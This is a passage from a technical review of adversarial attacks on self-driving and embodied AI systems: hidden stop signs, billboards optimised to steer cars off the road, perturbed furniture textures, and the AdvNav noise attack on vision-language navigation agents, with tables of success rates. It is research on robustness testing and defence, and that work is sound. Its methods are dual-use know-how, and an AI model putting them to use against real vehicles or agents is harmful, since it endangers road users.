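For RP2 at 25 mph, correcting only the weighting raised the average success rate from 71.2% to 74.2%, but violations rose from 0% to 90%. The share of missed detections at 10 to 15 m rose much more than the average, from 23.8% to 51.2%. A tracker that needs four detections in a row will often fail to start a track when the detector finds the sign only about half the time.

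Wang and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern, meant to hide a pedestrian, in a whole system. The unmodified pattern led to collisions in an average of 47% of runs, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The finding that existing attacks had no effect on the car therefore applies only to stop signs and hard braking.

These results come from a simulation that used a table of detection rates instead of running the detector on simulated images. The test therefore reproduced the car's changing distance but not the effects of its exact position, vibration or motion blur. Wang and colleagues measured the rates on sunny days with a phone camera. Their search had full access to the detector's weights, and they acknowledge that the effect on real self-driving cars is still unclear.

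### How a tracker can prolong an error

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, had already analysed how trackers handle missed detections. They cite a recommended setting that deletes a track after two seconds without a detection, or 60 images at 30 images a second. An attack that only hides the object must therefore succeed on 60 images in a row. They express this as a success rate above 98%, since 59 out of 60 is not enough. But if outcomes on different images are independent, even a 99% rate gives only a 55% chance of 60 consecutive misses, and a 90% chance requires a rate of about 99.8%.

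The delay can also work against the car. A tracker estimates an object's velocity from its recent positions, so Jia and colleagues looked for perturbations that shift the detected box slightly instead of only erasing it. The tracker then treats the object as moving sideways and predicts the wrong next position. When the detector finds the real object again, the tracker may not match it to the old track. The false track can last two seconds, and the real object can be missing for 0.2 seconds while the tracker waits for enough detections to start a new track.

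On 20 video clips, the attack had to fool the detector in two or three consecutive images on average to succeed. With three images, its success rate was almost 100%, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the object. Jia and colleagues chose the clips by hand. They added the perturbations digitally to recorded video, so the test was open-loop and didn't measure whether a car would brake or crash. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) also concludes that tracking makes attacks harder but does not prevent carefully designed ones.

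### Commercial cars that remember signs

Tests on production cars can check the simulation results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was an early attempt at such a test. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they generated patterns meant to hide signs from public detectors and tried them on the cars. They tested 30 combinations of three attacks, two public detectors and five pairings of car and sign type, and ran each combination three times.

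In 28 of the 30 cases, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, the attack hid a stop sign in all three runs, both times from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for patterns transferred to other networks. One of those papers had also reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but its attack failed on all four cars tested here.

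The researchers then tested how long the cars keep a sign in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only after passing its position. This memory seems to be designed deliberately, whereas some navigation agents learn theirs in training.

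To stay hidden from such a car, a sign must go undetected during every part of the approach that is long enough for the car to store it. A pattern that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. If the approach has $m$ such parts and each pattern succeeds in any one of them with probability $x$, the overall success rates are

$$\text{hiding: } x^m \qquad\qquad \text{false sign: } 1-(1-x)^m$$

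For $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, these are about 3% and 97%. When the researchers applied a version of this model to measured detection rates, SIB's hiding attack fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, while its false-sign attack reached 87.6%. The hiding attack had the higher image-level average.

The formulas again assume independence. If a pattern tends to work either throughout an approach or not at all, the hiding rate in the example could be as high as 50%. Memory also can't fully explain the cars' resistance. The only car fooled was one of the three that remembered signs, and the car without this memory resisted all six attacks on it. The patterns may have transferred badly to the cars' networks.

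For safety, the researchers drove at only 5 mph. The 50 m approach takes about 22 seconds at that speed, compared with less than four at 30 mph, so the car has far more chances to detect and store the sign. The researchers used the dashboard display as the oracle, counting an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. They did not test whether any of the cars would have braked.

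## A roadside billboard optimised along the car's path

A steering network receives the whole camera image, including any billboards beside the road. A tester can put any picture on a billboard without changing the correct steering angle. This avoids a problem with the earlier still-image tests, where shifting a frame sideways could also change the correct angle. The perturbation set contains every picture that fits on the board, however conspicuous. In this section, robustness means that of the whole car, except in the discussion of *DeepBillboard*, whose tests measured only the network's steering angles.

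### One picture for a whole recorded drive

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepBillboard*, searched for a single printable picture that would mislead a steering network in every frame of a drive past a billboard. They chose billboards partly because anyone can rent one and no strict rules govern what it looks like. They recorded the drive first and then solved

$$\min_{\Delta} \sum_i -L\big(f(x_i + p_i(\Delta)),\, A_i\big)$$

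Here $\Delta$ is the picture and $x_i$ is a recorded frame. The function $p_i$ shrinks and tilts the picture to fit the billboard's place in that frame. $A_i$ is the network's steering angle for the frame without the picture, and $L$ measures how far the angle with the picture is from $A_i$. Because of the minus sign, minimising the sum makes the differences as large as possible. The tester also chooses whether the steering errors should be to the left or right.

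Every change to the picture affects all the frames, and a colour that increases the error from far away may reduce it at close range. For each frame, Zhou and colleagues therefore changed only the pixels with the most effect on its steering angle. They normally kept a change only if it increased the total error over all frames. They also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

For the physical test, the researchers put a 6-by-4-foot board beside a straight campus road and recorded training videos at 10 mph. They then mounted the optimised pictures on the board and drove past again at 20 mph, in sunshine, under cloud and at dusk. The average steering error ranged from 4.86 to 26.44 degrees. A person drove throughout because the researchers had no autonomous car. The network only calculated a steering angle for each video frame, so the test was open-loop.

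The errors were also well below those the optimisation predicted from the training videos. Across the six tests, the measured average ranged from 32% to 77% of the predicted one. Zhou and colleagues call the difference slight in many cases, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 23.34 to 8.88 degrees in sunshine. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the drop doesn't include any effect of the car leaving its path.

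They counted a steering error above 19.8 degrees as dangerous, and 268 of 900 frames exceeded that limit. Like Ul Haq and colleagues' 2.5-degree limit, it comes from treating a steering angle as a heading. At 20 mph, a car with a heading error of 19.8 degrees moves a metre sideways in a third of a second. A car with 2.7 m between its axles and its front wheels turned by 19.8 degrees would move a little under 0.6 m sideways in that time. The angles seem likely to be those of the steering wheel, because some of the paper's plots have scales running to 160 degrees. In that case, the car would move only a few centimetres.

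### Why a working billboard can stop working

A picture optimised on a recorded drive loses its effect as it steers the car off the recorded path. Von Stein (2024) calls such attacks "self-defeating" in *Improving Robustness of DNN-Dependent ADS*. The car's view can change quickly. Von Stein and colleagues report that their simulated car turns at about 30 degrees per second at 40 km/h and full steering. Half a second of full left steering could therefore turn the car by up to 15 degrees, which would shift the billboard to the right in its view by the same angle.

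Zhou and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. Their training videos included routes shifted to the left and right, and they tried to record as many abnormal drives as possible. This widens the range of images, but the tester has to guess where the car will go. The car's path depends on the picture on the billboard, and the best picture depends on the images from that path, so the tester can't record exactly the right images in advance.

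### Optimise, drive one step, repeat

*DeepManeuver*, the method that von Stein and colleagues proposed in 2023, deals with this by running the simulator and the optimisation in turns. They call this state-adaptive testing, because the generator updates the perturbation as the car's state changes under its influence. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It works out which steering angle would move the car towards the manoeuvre that the tester wants, for example full left.
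2. It optimises the picture on all the images collected so far, using 400 iterations of projected gradient descent. It adds fresh random noise to the images in each iteration, so that the picture doesn't depend on a few exact pixels.
3. It puts the updated picture on the simulated billboard.
4. It advances the simulator by one step. The network outputs a steering command for the new view, and the car follows that command as far as its physical limits allow.
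5. It records the new camera image and the steering angle that the car actually reached.

The loop ends when the car has passed the billboard, crashed, left the road or is about to become unrecoverable. To judge the last condition, the program estimates the area the car could reach within one second. In normal driving, at least 60% of that area lies on the track, and the loop ends when the share falls below 60%.

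The result is one fixed picture. The billboard shows this picture from the start of each test run, whereas during generation the picture changed slightly at every step. The final version may work well on the last camera image, but if it doesn't also cause the earlier turns, the car will never reach the position from which the camera took that image.

The objective therefore has a part for the current step and a part for the steps already taken:

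$$\min_{\Delta}\; L_1\big(f(x_n + p_n(\Delta)),\, \theta^{*}\big) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} L_2\big(f(x_t + p_t(\Delta)),\, \psi_t\big)$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ measure error. The part with $L_1$ moves the network's output on the newest image $x_n$ towards the target angle $\theta^{*}$. The part with $L_2$ keeps its output on each earlier image $x_t$ close to $\psi_t$, the steering angle the car reached at that step.

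The choice of $\psi_t$ matters because a car's steering can't always match the network's output. Suppose steering ranges from $-1$ (full right) to 1 (full left), and the target is 1. On the first image the network outputs 0.8, but the steering only reaches 0.3 before the next image arrives. The program then uses squared errors to compare three candidate pictures.

| Picture | Output on the old image | Output on the new image | Loss if it preserves the actual 0.3 | Loss if it preserves the commanded 0.8 |
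|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

Picture B has the strongest effect on the new image, but it would turn the car to the right at the start. Pictures A and C produce the same movement at the first step, since the car can't steer beyond 0.3, and A then steers the car harder to the left. A is therefore selected when the search preserves the actual steering. If it preserved the command instead, it would select C and lose some of the effect on the new image in order to match a command that the car couldn't carry out.

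However, von Stein and colleagues used a different loss for their main experiment, in which the target was always full left or full right:

$$-\theta^{*} \cdot \mathrm{mean}(\text{network outputs} - \text{recorded angles})$$

The recorded angles are constants in this formula, so they don't affect the gradient. The search pushes the average output over all the images as far as possible in the target direction, and in the example it would choose C. The researchers preferred this loss because squared error gives the most weight to the step with the largest error. Going by this formula, the main results therefore test collecting new images along the car's changing path, but not preserving the actual steering.

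### Six scenarios

The experiment used BeamNG, a driving simulator with detailed vehicle physics, and DAVE-2, a steering network design from Nvidia. Von Stein and colleagues trained the network on 82,193 simulated images, after which it could follow the centre of its racetrack indefinitely. They placed a billboard beside a straight road, a right-hand curve and a left-hand curve, and tried to force the car off each road to the left and to the right, for a total of six scenarios.

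They divided the board into a grid of 5×5, 10×10 or 15×15 coloured cells. For every scenario, grid and method, they generated 50 billboards and drove past each one ten times. Repeated runs differ because the simulator includes random noise. A run counted as a success for the generator if the car crashed or left the road.

*DeepManeuver* compares its method with its own reimplementation of *DeepBillboard* and with DBB+, which adds random noise during optimisation and a second recording of the undisturbed drive. DBB+ still optimises the picture only once, after the recording. Each table cell gives the success rates in per cent for the 5×5, 10×10 and 15×15 grids, in that order.

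| Road and forced direction | DeepBillboard | DBB+ | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, left | 0.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.8 / 5.8 / 0.2 | 26.4 / 30.4 / 21.0 |
| Straight, right | 99.3 / 99.4 / 98.7 | 99.4 / 99.6 / 99.0 | 99.2 / 99.8 / 88.6 |
| Right-hand curve, left | 0.2 / 8.8 / 17.6 | 6.4 / 12.9 / 16.6 | 54.6 / 10.8 / 3.4 |
| Right-hand curve, right | 47.2 / 15.0 / 6.3 | 99.6 / 79.0 / 65.0 | 100.0 / 94.2 / 81.6 |
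| Left-hand curve, left | 1.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.2 / 1.4 / 0.0 |
| Left-hand curve, right | 67.6 / 8.2 / 0.0 | 88.2 / 8.0 / 0.2 | 85.6 / 31.2 / 6.0 |

On average over the 18 combinations, *DeepBillboard* succeeded in 26.1% of runs, DBB+ in 38.3% and *DeepManeuver* in 46.9%. The paper's abstract reports *DeepManeuver*'s advantage over *DeepBillboard*, 20.7 percentage points, but more than half of that comes from noise and an extra recording, neither of which requires state-adaptive testing. Its advantage over DBB+, 8.6 percentage points, is a better measure of what the new loop adds.

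The gap between DBB+ and *DeepManeuver* may still be partly due to extra computation. DBB+ runs its 400 iterations once, while *DeepManeuver* runs 400 at every step. Zhou and colleagues found that progress slowed after about 400 iterations, so more iterations on the same recording would probably not have closed the gap.

The advantage also varies a lot. *DeepManeuver* did worse than DBB+ in five of the 18 combinations and tied in one. Its clearest loss was on the right-hand curve with left as the target and the finest grid, where it succeeded in 3.4% of runs, compared with 17.6% for *DeepBillboard*. On the same road with the coarsest grid, it succeeded in 54.6%, compared with 0.2% for *DeepBillboard*.

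Almost any method could force the car right on the straight road. Von Stein and colleagues blame the training data, since the training track had five right-hand curves and only one left-hand curve. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the network on mirrored images. They also left billboards with random patterns out of the comparison, so it can't show how much optimisation a right turn needed.

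Average steering error would have been a poor way to rank the methods. On the straight road, when the target was to the left, *DeepManeuver*'s pictures shifted the average steering angle slightly to the right, although they forced the most cars off the road. *DeepBillboard*'s pictures on the two finer grids shifted it slightly to the left, as intended, but caused no failures. Von Stein and colleagues report that the unsuccessful *DeepManeuver* runs drifted a little to the right. The network's corrections after a swerve to the left may also have affected the average.

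### How safe the network looks

On the straight road, *DeepBillboard* forced the car off to the left in 3 of 1,500 runs. *DeepManeuver* did so in 389 of 1,500 runs with the same network, road and billboard. A tester using only *DeepBillboard* would probably have concluded that the car was nearly immune to this failure.

Even the stronger generator misses many failures. Any picture on the 5×5 grid also fits on the 15×15 grid, since each coarse cell covers a block of nine fine ones, so the car can't be more robust against the finer grid in the worst case. Yet *DeepManeuver*'s success rate on the right-hand curve, with left as the target, fell from 54.6% on the coarser grid to 3.4% on the finer one. This drop reflects the limits of the search more than the robustness of the car. Von Stein and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to overfitting, in which a detailed picture works on the images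 from the generation run but not on the slightly different ones in the test runs.

The generator's settings matter about as much as the choice of method. In a separate test on the straight road, von Stein and colleagues tried to force the car left with a 10×10 board and varied the strength of the noise. The optimisation began 24 m before the board. *DeepManeuver* succeeded in 3.4% of runs without noise, 45.4% at the best setting and 9.4% with twice that noise. DBB+ never exceeded 1.0%. The main experiment used a setting that gave 31.2% in this test, so its results probably understate what *DeepManeuver* can do.

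As with attacks on image classifiers, the share of runs in which a car withstands the attack is at best an upper bound on its robustness. An average success rate of 30.4% over 50 billboards could mean that about 15 of them always work or that each one works about 30% of the time, so the success rate of the most effective billboard would be more useful for a worst-case estimate. None of these rates can be used to estimate how often a car would leave the road beside an ordinary advertisement, because nobody chose the pictures to represent real advertising.

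*DeepManeuver*'s stronger search takes longer. With optimisation starting 28 m before the board, it took an average of 405 seconds per picture, compared with 53 for *DeepBillboard*. At those rates, fifty pictures take about 5.6 hours with *DeepManeuver* and 44 minutes with *DeepBillboard*. *DeepBillboard* could produce seven or eight pictures in the time *DeepManeuver* takes to produce one, but with only three failures in 1,500 runs on the straight road, keeping the best of eight would rarely have helped there.

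### Making the car follow a planned path

*DeepManeuver* can also target a sequence of positions. It then recalculates the target angle at every step from the car's position and heading, and moves on to the next point when the car reaches the current one. These tests used squared error, so the recorded steering angles did influence the search. Von Stein and colleagues tested three manoeuvres, with 25 billboards for each manoeuvre and ten runs per billboard. The car had to pass within 1 m of every point.

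The success rates were 98.6% for driving into the billboard, 68.4% for cutting a corner and 51.5% for changing lanes. Hitting the billboard was probably easiest because the car follows its normal path and turns only near the end. The generation and test runs were therefore very similar. Many of the failed lane changes were near misses, and a limit of 2 m would have raised the lane-change success rate to over 85%.

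No other available method could be used to attempt these manoeuvres, so there is no baseline. The tests show how precisely a fixed picture can control this network. Cutting a corner or changing lanes isn't necessarily a safety violation, since the car may be on the road with nothing in its way. For a safety test, an engineer would have to choose points that lead the car to a real hazard, such as a parked vehicle or the wrong side of the road.

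### How far the comparison can be trusted

*DeepBillboard* had no runnable public code, so von Stein and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper and the available files. They started every method from a grey board because starting with some colour values at their maximum hampers the optimisation. This argument is reasonable, but Zhou and colleagues had started from gold or yellow and reported that the initial colour affects the result, so the change leaves some doubt about the baseline.

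The choice of recordings may matter more. Zhou and colleagues used shifted routes and abnormal drives to cover some of the positions a misled car might reach. The reimplementation appears to have used only the undisturbed drive, and DBB+ added a second recording of the same kind. A version with varied routes would have been a stronger baseline for *DeepManeuver*, and a less demanding alternative if it had done nearly as well. Since von Stein and colleagues have published their code and data, other researchers could test such a version.

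The network was also easy to attack. Von Stein and colleagues describe DAVE-2 as simpler than current designs and say they trained it with just enough data to drive consistently on one track. They expect all three methods to do worse against a better network. *DeepManeuver*'s lead could also grow or shrink, and results from one network aren't enough to tell which.

The study took place entirely in simulation. The program pasted a warped copy of the new picture into the camera image instead of having the simulator render it on the billboard. This is faster but may miss effects of lighting and surface. *DeepBillboard*'s physical test used a real board in real light, but a human drove the car, so neither study combined a physical billboard with a car that acted on the network's output.

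### A screen that responds to the car

A printed billboard has to use one picture for the car's whole approach. *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with a screen. A camera on the billboard estimates the approaching car's position and heading, and the screen shows the picture for that position. This mostly removes the need for a single picture that works both from far away and at close range.

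For each relative position $p_i$ and camera image $C_i$, their method finds a picture $M$ that moves the network's output towards a desired angle $s_i$:

$$\min_M \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\,|f(T(C_i \text{ with } M)) - s_i|\,\big] + R(M)$$

$T$ is a random change, such as a small shift, a blur or a different brightness, much as in the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. $R$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The researchers built up the set of positions by repeatedly generating a picture, calculating where the car would go in response, and using the new position for the next picture.

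That procedure already accounts for the car's reaction when generating the perturbation, four years before *DeepManeuver*. Von Stein and colleagues nevertheless call theirs the first state-adaptive testing approach for autonomous vehicles. They point out that Patel and colleagues generate a perturbation for each position rather than one for the whole path, and that the screen needs precise tracking of the car. Those differences are real, but the claim to be first seems too broad and would be easier to defend if it were limited to a single fixed picture.

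Patel and colleagues tested two scenarios in the CARLA simulator, using a driving network whose training included recoveries from abnormal positions. In the first, a sequence of pictures made a car on a straight road turn left into the wrong lane, but a single picture did not. The sequence also worked in heavy rain with other traffic, where the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. In the second, a single picture made a car go straight on when it should have turned right, including at dusk.

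They reported example trajectories but no success rates, so their results can't be compared with those in the table above. Von Stein and colleagues wanted to include the method in their study but found no code and too little detail to rebuild it. The two scenarios suggest that a changing picture isn't always necessary. Changing the picture may help most when the car has to make a new turn, as in the lane change, rather than miss one.

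### Patterns that look like real pictures

*DeepManeuver*'s billboards are grids of coloured squares. An attacker would worry that people might notice them, but a test engineer would worry about whether a car would ever encounter anything like them. Von Stein (2025), in *NATURALADV*, tried to make a strong pattern look like an ordinary picture while keeping its effect on the car.

The method starts with a pattern that works well and a harmless target picture. It changes the pattern in small gradient steps, using a loss with two weighted terms, one for resemblance to the harmless picture and one for keeping the network's steering close to what the original pattern caused. The structural similarity index measures resemblance by comparing the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical.

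| Weight on resemblance | Weight on steering | Similarity to the harmless picture | Crash rate | Average distance from road centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 53% | 2.75 m |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 22% | 2.45 m |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 18% | 2.37 m |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 2% | 2.31 m |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0% | 2.21 m |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0% | 2.24 m |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 2.23 m |

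A weight of only 0.10 on resemblance cut the crash rate by more than half, and the picture was slightly less similar to the target than before. With equal weights, the similarity was still only 0.46, and the car crashed in 2% of runs. Von Stein correctly notes that the pattern can still crash the vehicle at that setting, but this is a modest result. The distance from the road centre was 2.23 m even with the harmless picture, so the pattern doesn't account for most of the distance in the other rows.

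The way the method preserves steering may explain part of the drop in strength. It compares the network's outputs on images from a drive without an adversarial pattern, so it has the same weakness as *DeepBillboard*. A disguised picture could cause the intended steering on those images but stop working once the car turns. Von Stein suggests building the naturalness loss into *DeepManeuver*'s loop, which would let a tester measure how much the disguise itself weakens the attack.

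In her dissertation from the same year, *Improving Robustness for ADS*, von Stein reports that the definition of naturalness and the optimisation technique both significantly affect a pattern's strength. She concludes that a pattern can look like a harmless picture and still cause system-level failures. The crash rates in the table support this only for patterns that weakly resemble the picture.

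## Navigation agents that remember what they saw

The steering network in the billboard tests computes each command from the current image alone. A robot that has to find the kitchen and report what is on the table must also choose where to look and combine views from different places. In this section, robustness refers to the whole agent, except in the discussion of active viewing, where the tests measured only recognition.

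### Perturbing the furniture

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested agents on embodied question answering. A simulator puts the agent in a furnished house and gives it a question such as "What room is the chessboard located in?" The agent navigates by camera, decides when to stop, and answers from the views it has collected. Each run starts 10, 30 or 50 steps from the object in the question.

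The perturbation set contains changes to the surface textures of objects that alter each pixel of the rendered image by at most 32 brightness levels out of 255, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

The search first has to decide which objects to change, and it uses the agent's past views for this. For each view $t$ in the history $H$, it measures how much the features that the network computes from that view support the correct answer $y$:

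$$w_t = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{n} \frac{1}{uv} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial P(y \mid H)}{\partial Z^{n}_{i,j}}\Big)$$

Each $Z^n$ is a feature map, a grid of $u \times v$ numbers inside the network. A large weight means that strengthening the features from that view would make the correct answer more likely. The search rescales the weights, keeps the three views with the largest weights, and changes the texture of every object visible in them to lower the probability of the correct answer. It counts each view's gradient in proportion to that view's weight. If a sofa appears in two views with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and a laptop appears in one view with a weight of 0.2, the sofa would change four times as much as the laptop when the gradients are equal.

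A texture also has to work from several angles, so the search averages over five viewpoints spread across 180 degrees, each one metre from the object. This is similar to the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. Liu and colleagues replaced the simulator's renderer with a differentiable one to compute gradients for the textures.

They compared their method with two earlier methods, MeshAdv and one by Zeng and colleagues, which perturb static 3D scenes and ignore the agent's earlier views. The table gives the results for PACMAN, the agent they used to generate the textures. For the last column, they generated textures meant to make the agent stop too early.

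| Perturbation | Correct answers, 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | Share of the distance covered, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.23% | 44.19% | 39.94% | 33% |
| MeshAdv | 16.07% | 15.34% | 13.11% | 31% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 17.15% | 16.38% | 14.32% | 32% |
| Liu and colleagues | 6.17% | 4.26% | 3.42% | 2% |

The new method is clearly stronger, but much of its advantage in question answering may come from perturbing more objects. For questions about where something is, accuracy fell to 4.67% when the search changed several objects and to 28.51% when it changed only one. The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they make sense only as the remaining accuracy. Using more past views helped much less with question answering, because the extra views mostly showed the same objects.

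The effect on navigation doesn't depend on memory either. Liu and colleagues also tried their textures on NAV-React, an agent without memory. Starting 50 steps away, it normally covered 27% of the distance to the target. With the textures, it finished slightly further from the target than it had started.

The textures' effect depended less on the agent's path than the billboards' effect did. When the researchers kept the textures but started the agent in random rooms, it answered 7% to 8% of questions correctly, compared with 4% to 6% from the original starting points and 39% to 51% without a perturbation. A new path may have weakened the effect so little because a wrong answer doesn't require a precise sequence of turns.

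The textures worked less well in the simulator's original renderer. Liu and colleagues suggest that image compression and small rendering differences weakened them, and a real room would add larger differences. Adversarial training raised the agent's accuracy under attack from 5.67% to 23.56% on a separate set of 110 questions, even though the researchers generated new textures against the retrained agent.

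### Memory as part of the system state

In the control loop described earlier, the network's command depended only on the current reading $o_t$. An agent with memory $m$ needs two equations:

$$u_t = f(o_t, m_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = q(o_t, m_{t-1})$$

The function $q$ updates the memory $m$ after each reading. The system state now includes $m$ as well as the robot's position and speed, so two identical images can produce different commands. An image labelled with a correct action is no longer a complete test case, because the correct action may depend on what the robot saw earlier.

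A made-up delivery robot is in a corridor with two junctions. A sign at the first junction says that the laboratory is straight on, then left. A perturbation on the sign makes the network misread "left" as "right".

| Place | Camera image | Action with the original sign | Action with the perturbed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | The sign | Straight on | Straight on |
| Second junction | Bare walls, the same in both runs | Left | Right |

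The robot acts correctly while the perturbation is in view and makes its mistake when it is out of sight. A tester who checks the action for each image would find no error at the first junction. At the second junction, the image is unmodified, and the tester would find the error only by giving the network the memory from the perturbed run.

A robot whose memories fade can still act on an old error. Suppose the robot stores a single score, multiplies it by 0.9 at each new image, and adds 1 if it reads "left" in the image or subtracts 1 if it reads "right". Five misread images of the sign bring the score to $-4.1$. After 20 images of bare wall, it is still $-0.5$, and the robot turns right because the score is negative.

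If a second, unperturbed sign stands at the second junction, one correct reading changes the score from $-0.5$ to 0.55, and the robot turns left. If the junctions are only five images apart, the score on arrival is $-2.4$ and becomes positive only after three correct readings, so the robot goes the wrong way unless it waits for all three before turning. The tracking filters in the stop-sign tests could also prolong an error, but usually for a couple of seconds, while a navigation agent may keep a misreading for the whole run.

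### Blurred, missing and outdated memories

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) tested this dependence directly in three agents built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. In vision-language navigation, an agent receives a written route description and has to stop close to the goal. The study blurred a growing share of the images in the agents' memories and measured how often the agents completed their routes.

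| Agent | No blur | 50% of memory blurred | 90% of memory blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 55.97% | 50.00% | 35.82% |
| DualVLN | 48.51% | 44.03% | 21.64% |
| AwareVLN | 58.21% | 49.25% | 15.67% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 134 runs, so differences of a few points could easily be chance, including DualVLN doing better with 40% of its memory blurred than with none. The losses at 90% are too large to be chance. The paper also measured how much the blurring changed the next action at fixed points along the correct route, but cautions that this open-loop measure doesn't show whether the action was right with or without blurring.

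Removing all of an agent's memory can stop it from navigating successfully. In *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), an agent's success rate in familiar buildings fell from 62.7% to zero when the researchers removed all its stored images. The agent had learned to navigate with those images, so an empty memory was an unfamiliar input. An agent trained without memory might do better.

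Unlike blurring, which only removes information, the misread sign in the corridor example adds false information. *When Memory Lies* (2026) is closer to that case. Its agents cross a grid with holes. They have a correct description of the current grid and 64 notes in memory, some of them outdated. A note may mark a square as safe when the current description shows a hole there. Removing the misleading notes can reduce deaths, even though the agent's observations stay the same. The notes were outdated rather than adversarial, but a perturbed sign could leave the same kind of false note.

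### Moving to get another view

An agent that chooses its own views can also use them to correct a mistake. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a face-recognition system control of its camera. After each image, one network updates a stored belief about the face, and another uses this belief to choose how to turn the camera. The system bases its recognition decision on four views.

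The tests used simulated 3D faces wearing glasses, with an adversarial pattern covering 8% of the image. A dodging attack aims to stop the system from recognising the person, while an impersonation attack aims to make it mistake the person for a particular other person. The strongest existing attack, which optimises its pattern over viewpoints within 15 degrees, succeeded in 89% to 98% of attempts against the undefended network. Against the defence, it succeeded in 13.7% of dodging attempts and 7.2% of impersonation attempts. Accuracy on ordinary faces rose from 88.86% to 90.45% with the defence.

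Random camera movement gave little protection against this attack. With a standard network and random views, impersonation succeeded in 76.77% of attempts. Adding the network that stores a belief reduced the success rate to 30.77%, and learning where to look reduced it to 11.34%. Training on patches of random noise produced the rest of the improvement. The older attacks, which accounted less for changes of view, were much easier to stop. Random movement alone reduced the success rates of two of them from 100% to about 5% or less.

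Wu and colleagues did try perturbations optimised against the defence itself, in four ways.

| What the search targeted | Dodging success | Impersonation success |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer, averaged over random camera movements | 22.11% | 8.33% |
| The stored belief | 10.11% | 1.04% |
| The camera control, to keep the camera still | 16.84% | 9.38% |
| The whole sequence of four views | 15.79% | 7.29% |

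The search over the whole sequence did worse on both tasks than the one that averaged over random movements, although it used the system's actual gradients and should have done at least as well. Wu and colleagues suspect vanishing or exploding gradients, a problem that also made some image classifiers look more robust than they were. A better search might therefore find more successful patterns. Pattern size also matters. When the pattern covered 12% of the image, dodging succeeded in 34.84% of attempts even without optimisation against the defence.

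The system chooses each view for its immediate benefit and often returns to views it has already used. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a successor to plan over as many as 16 views. Against the strongest attacks optimised for each version, the dodging success rate fell from 22.11% to 14.43%. The impersonation success rate fell from 9.38% to 7.37%, a difference too small to mean much with 100 pairs of faces.

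The successor was less robust at classifying 3D objects. Standard attacks with full access to the classifier succeeded in 3% to 4% of attempts, but an attack optimised against the defence succeeded in 28.96%. That rate is still far below the 100% for the undefended network, and lower than the rate for every other defence in the comparison. Yang and colleagues also tested vehicle detection in the CARLA driving simulator. Four existing attacks reduced the undefended detector's average precision from 80.97% to between 28% and 39%, while the defended detector's precision stayed above 81%.

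In the face tests, the camera only rotates around the face, within fixed limits, and the system can take an extra view without any penalty. A delivery robot would have to spend time going back to the sign, or drive further into a junction before it knew which way to go. Moving also helps only if the perturbation loses its effect from the new position. The furniture textures covered viewpoints across 180 degrees, so an agent in one of those rooms could gain much less from another look than the face-recognition system did.

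### Noise over a whole route

*AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for visual noise that makes a vision-language navigation agent miss its goal. It adds the same smooth pattern, resembling haze or dust on the lens, to every camera image in a run. The search doesn't use gradients. It tries ten patterns per round for up to 20 rounds, and the agent attempts the whole route with each pattern.

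Most patterns don't change the route at all at first, so the final result gives the search little guidance. Li and colleagues therefore also compute a score from the agent's action probabilities:

$$R = \sum_{t} \big(z_t^{\text{wrong}} - z_t^{\text{right}}\big)$$

Here $z_t^{\text{right}}$ is the probability of the correct action at step $t$, and $z_t^{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability of the most likely wrong action. Suppose the correct action has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 over three steps, and the most likely wrong action has 0.05, 0.1 and 0.05. The score is $-2.4$. If another pattern lowers the correct action's probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 and raises the wrong action's to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the agent still takes the same route, but the score rises to $-0.7$, and the search continues from that pattern.

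In a smaller experiment, random search succeeded on 23.40% of routes, a search guided only by the final result on 30.85%, and one guided only by the action score on 45.74%. A search guided by both succeeded on 47.87%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 94 routes, so using both instead of the action score alone added two successful routes.

The main experiment used HAMT, a network trained for navigation, and MapGPT, which prompts a general vision-language model to choose each move. The attack success rate is the share of routes that the agent completed without a perturbation but failed with one.

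| Perturbation, each tuned by a search | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness change | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Black patch | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
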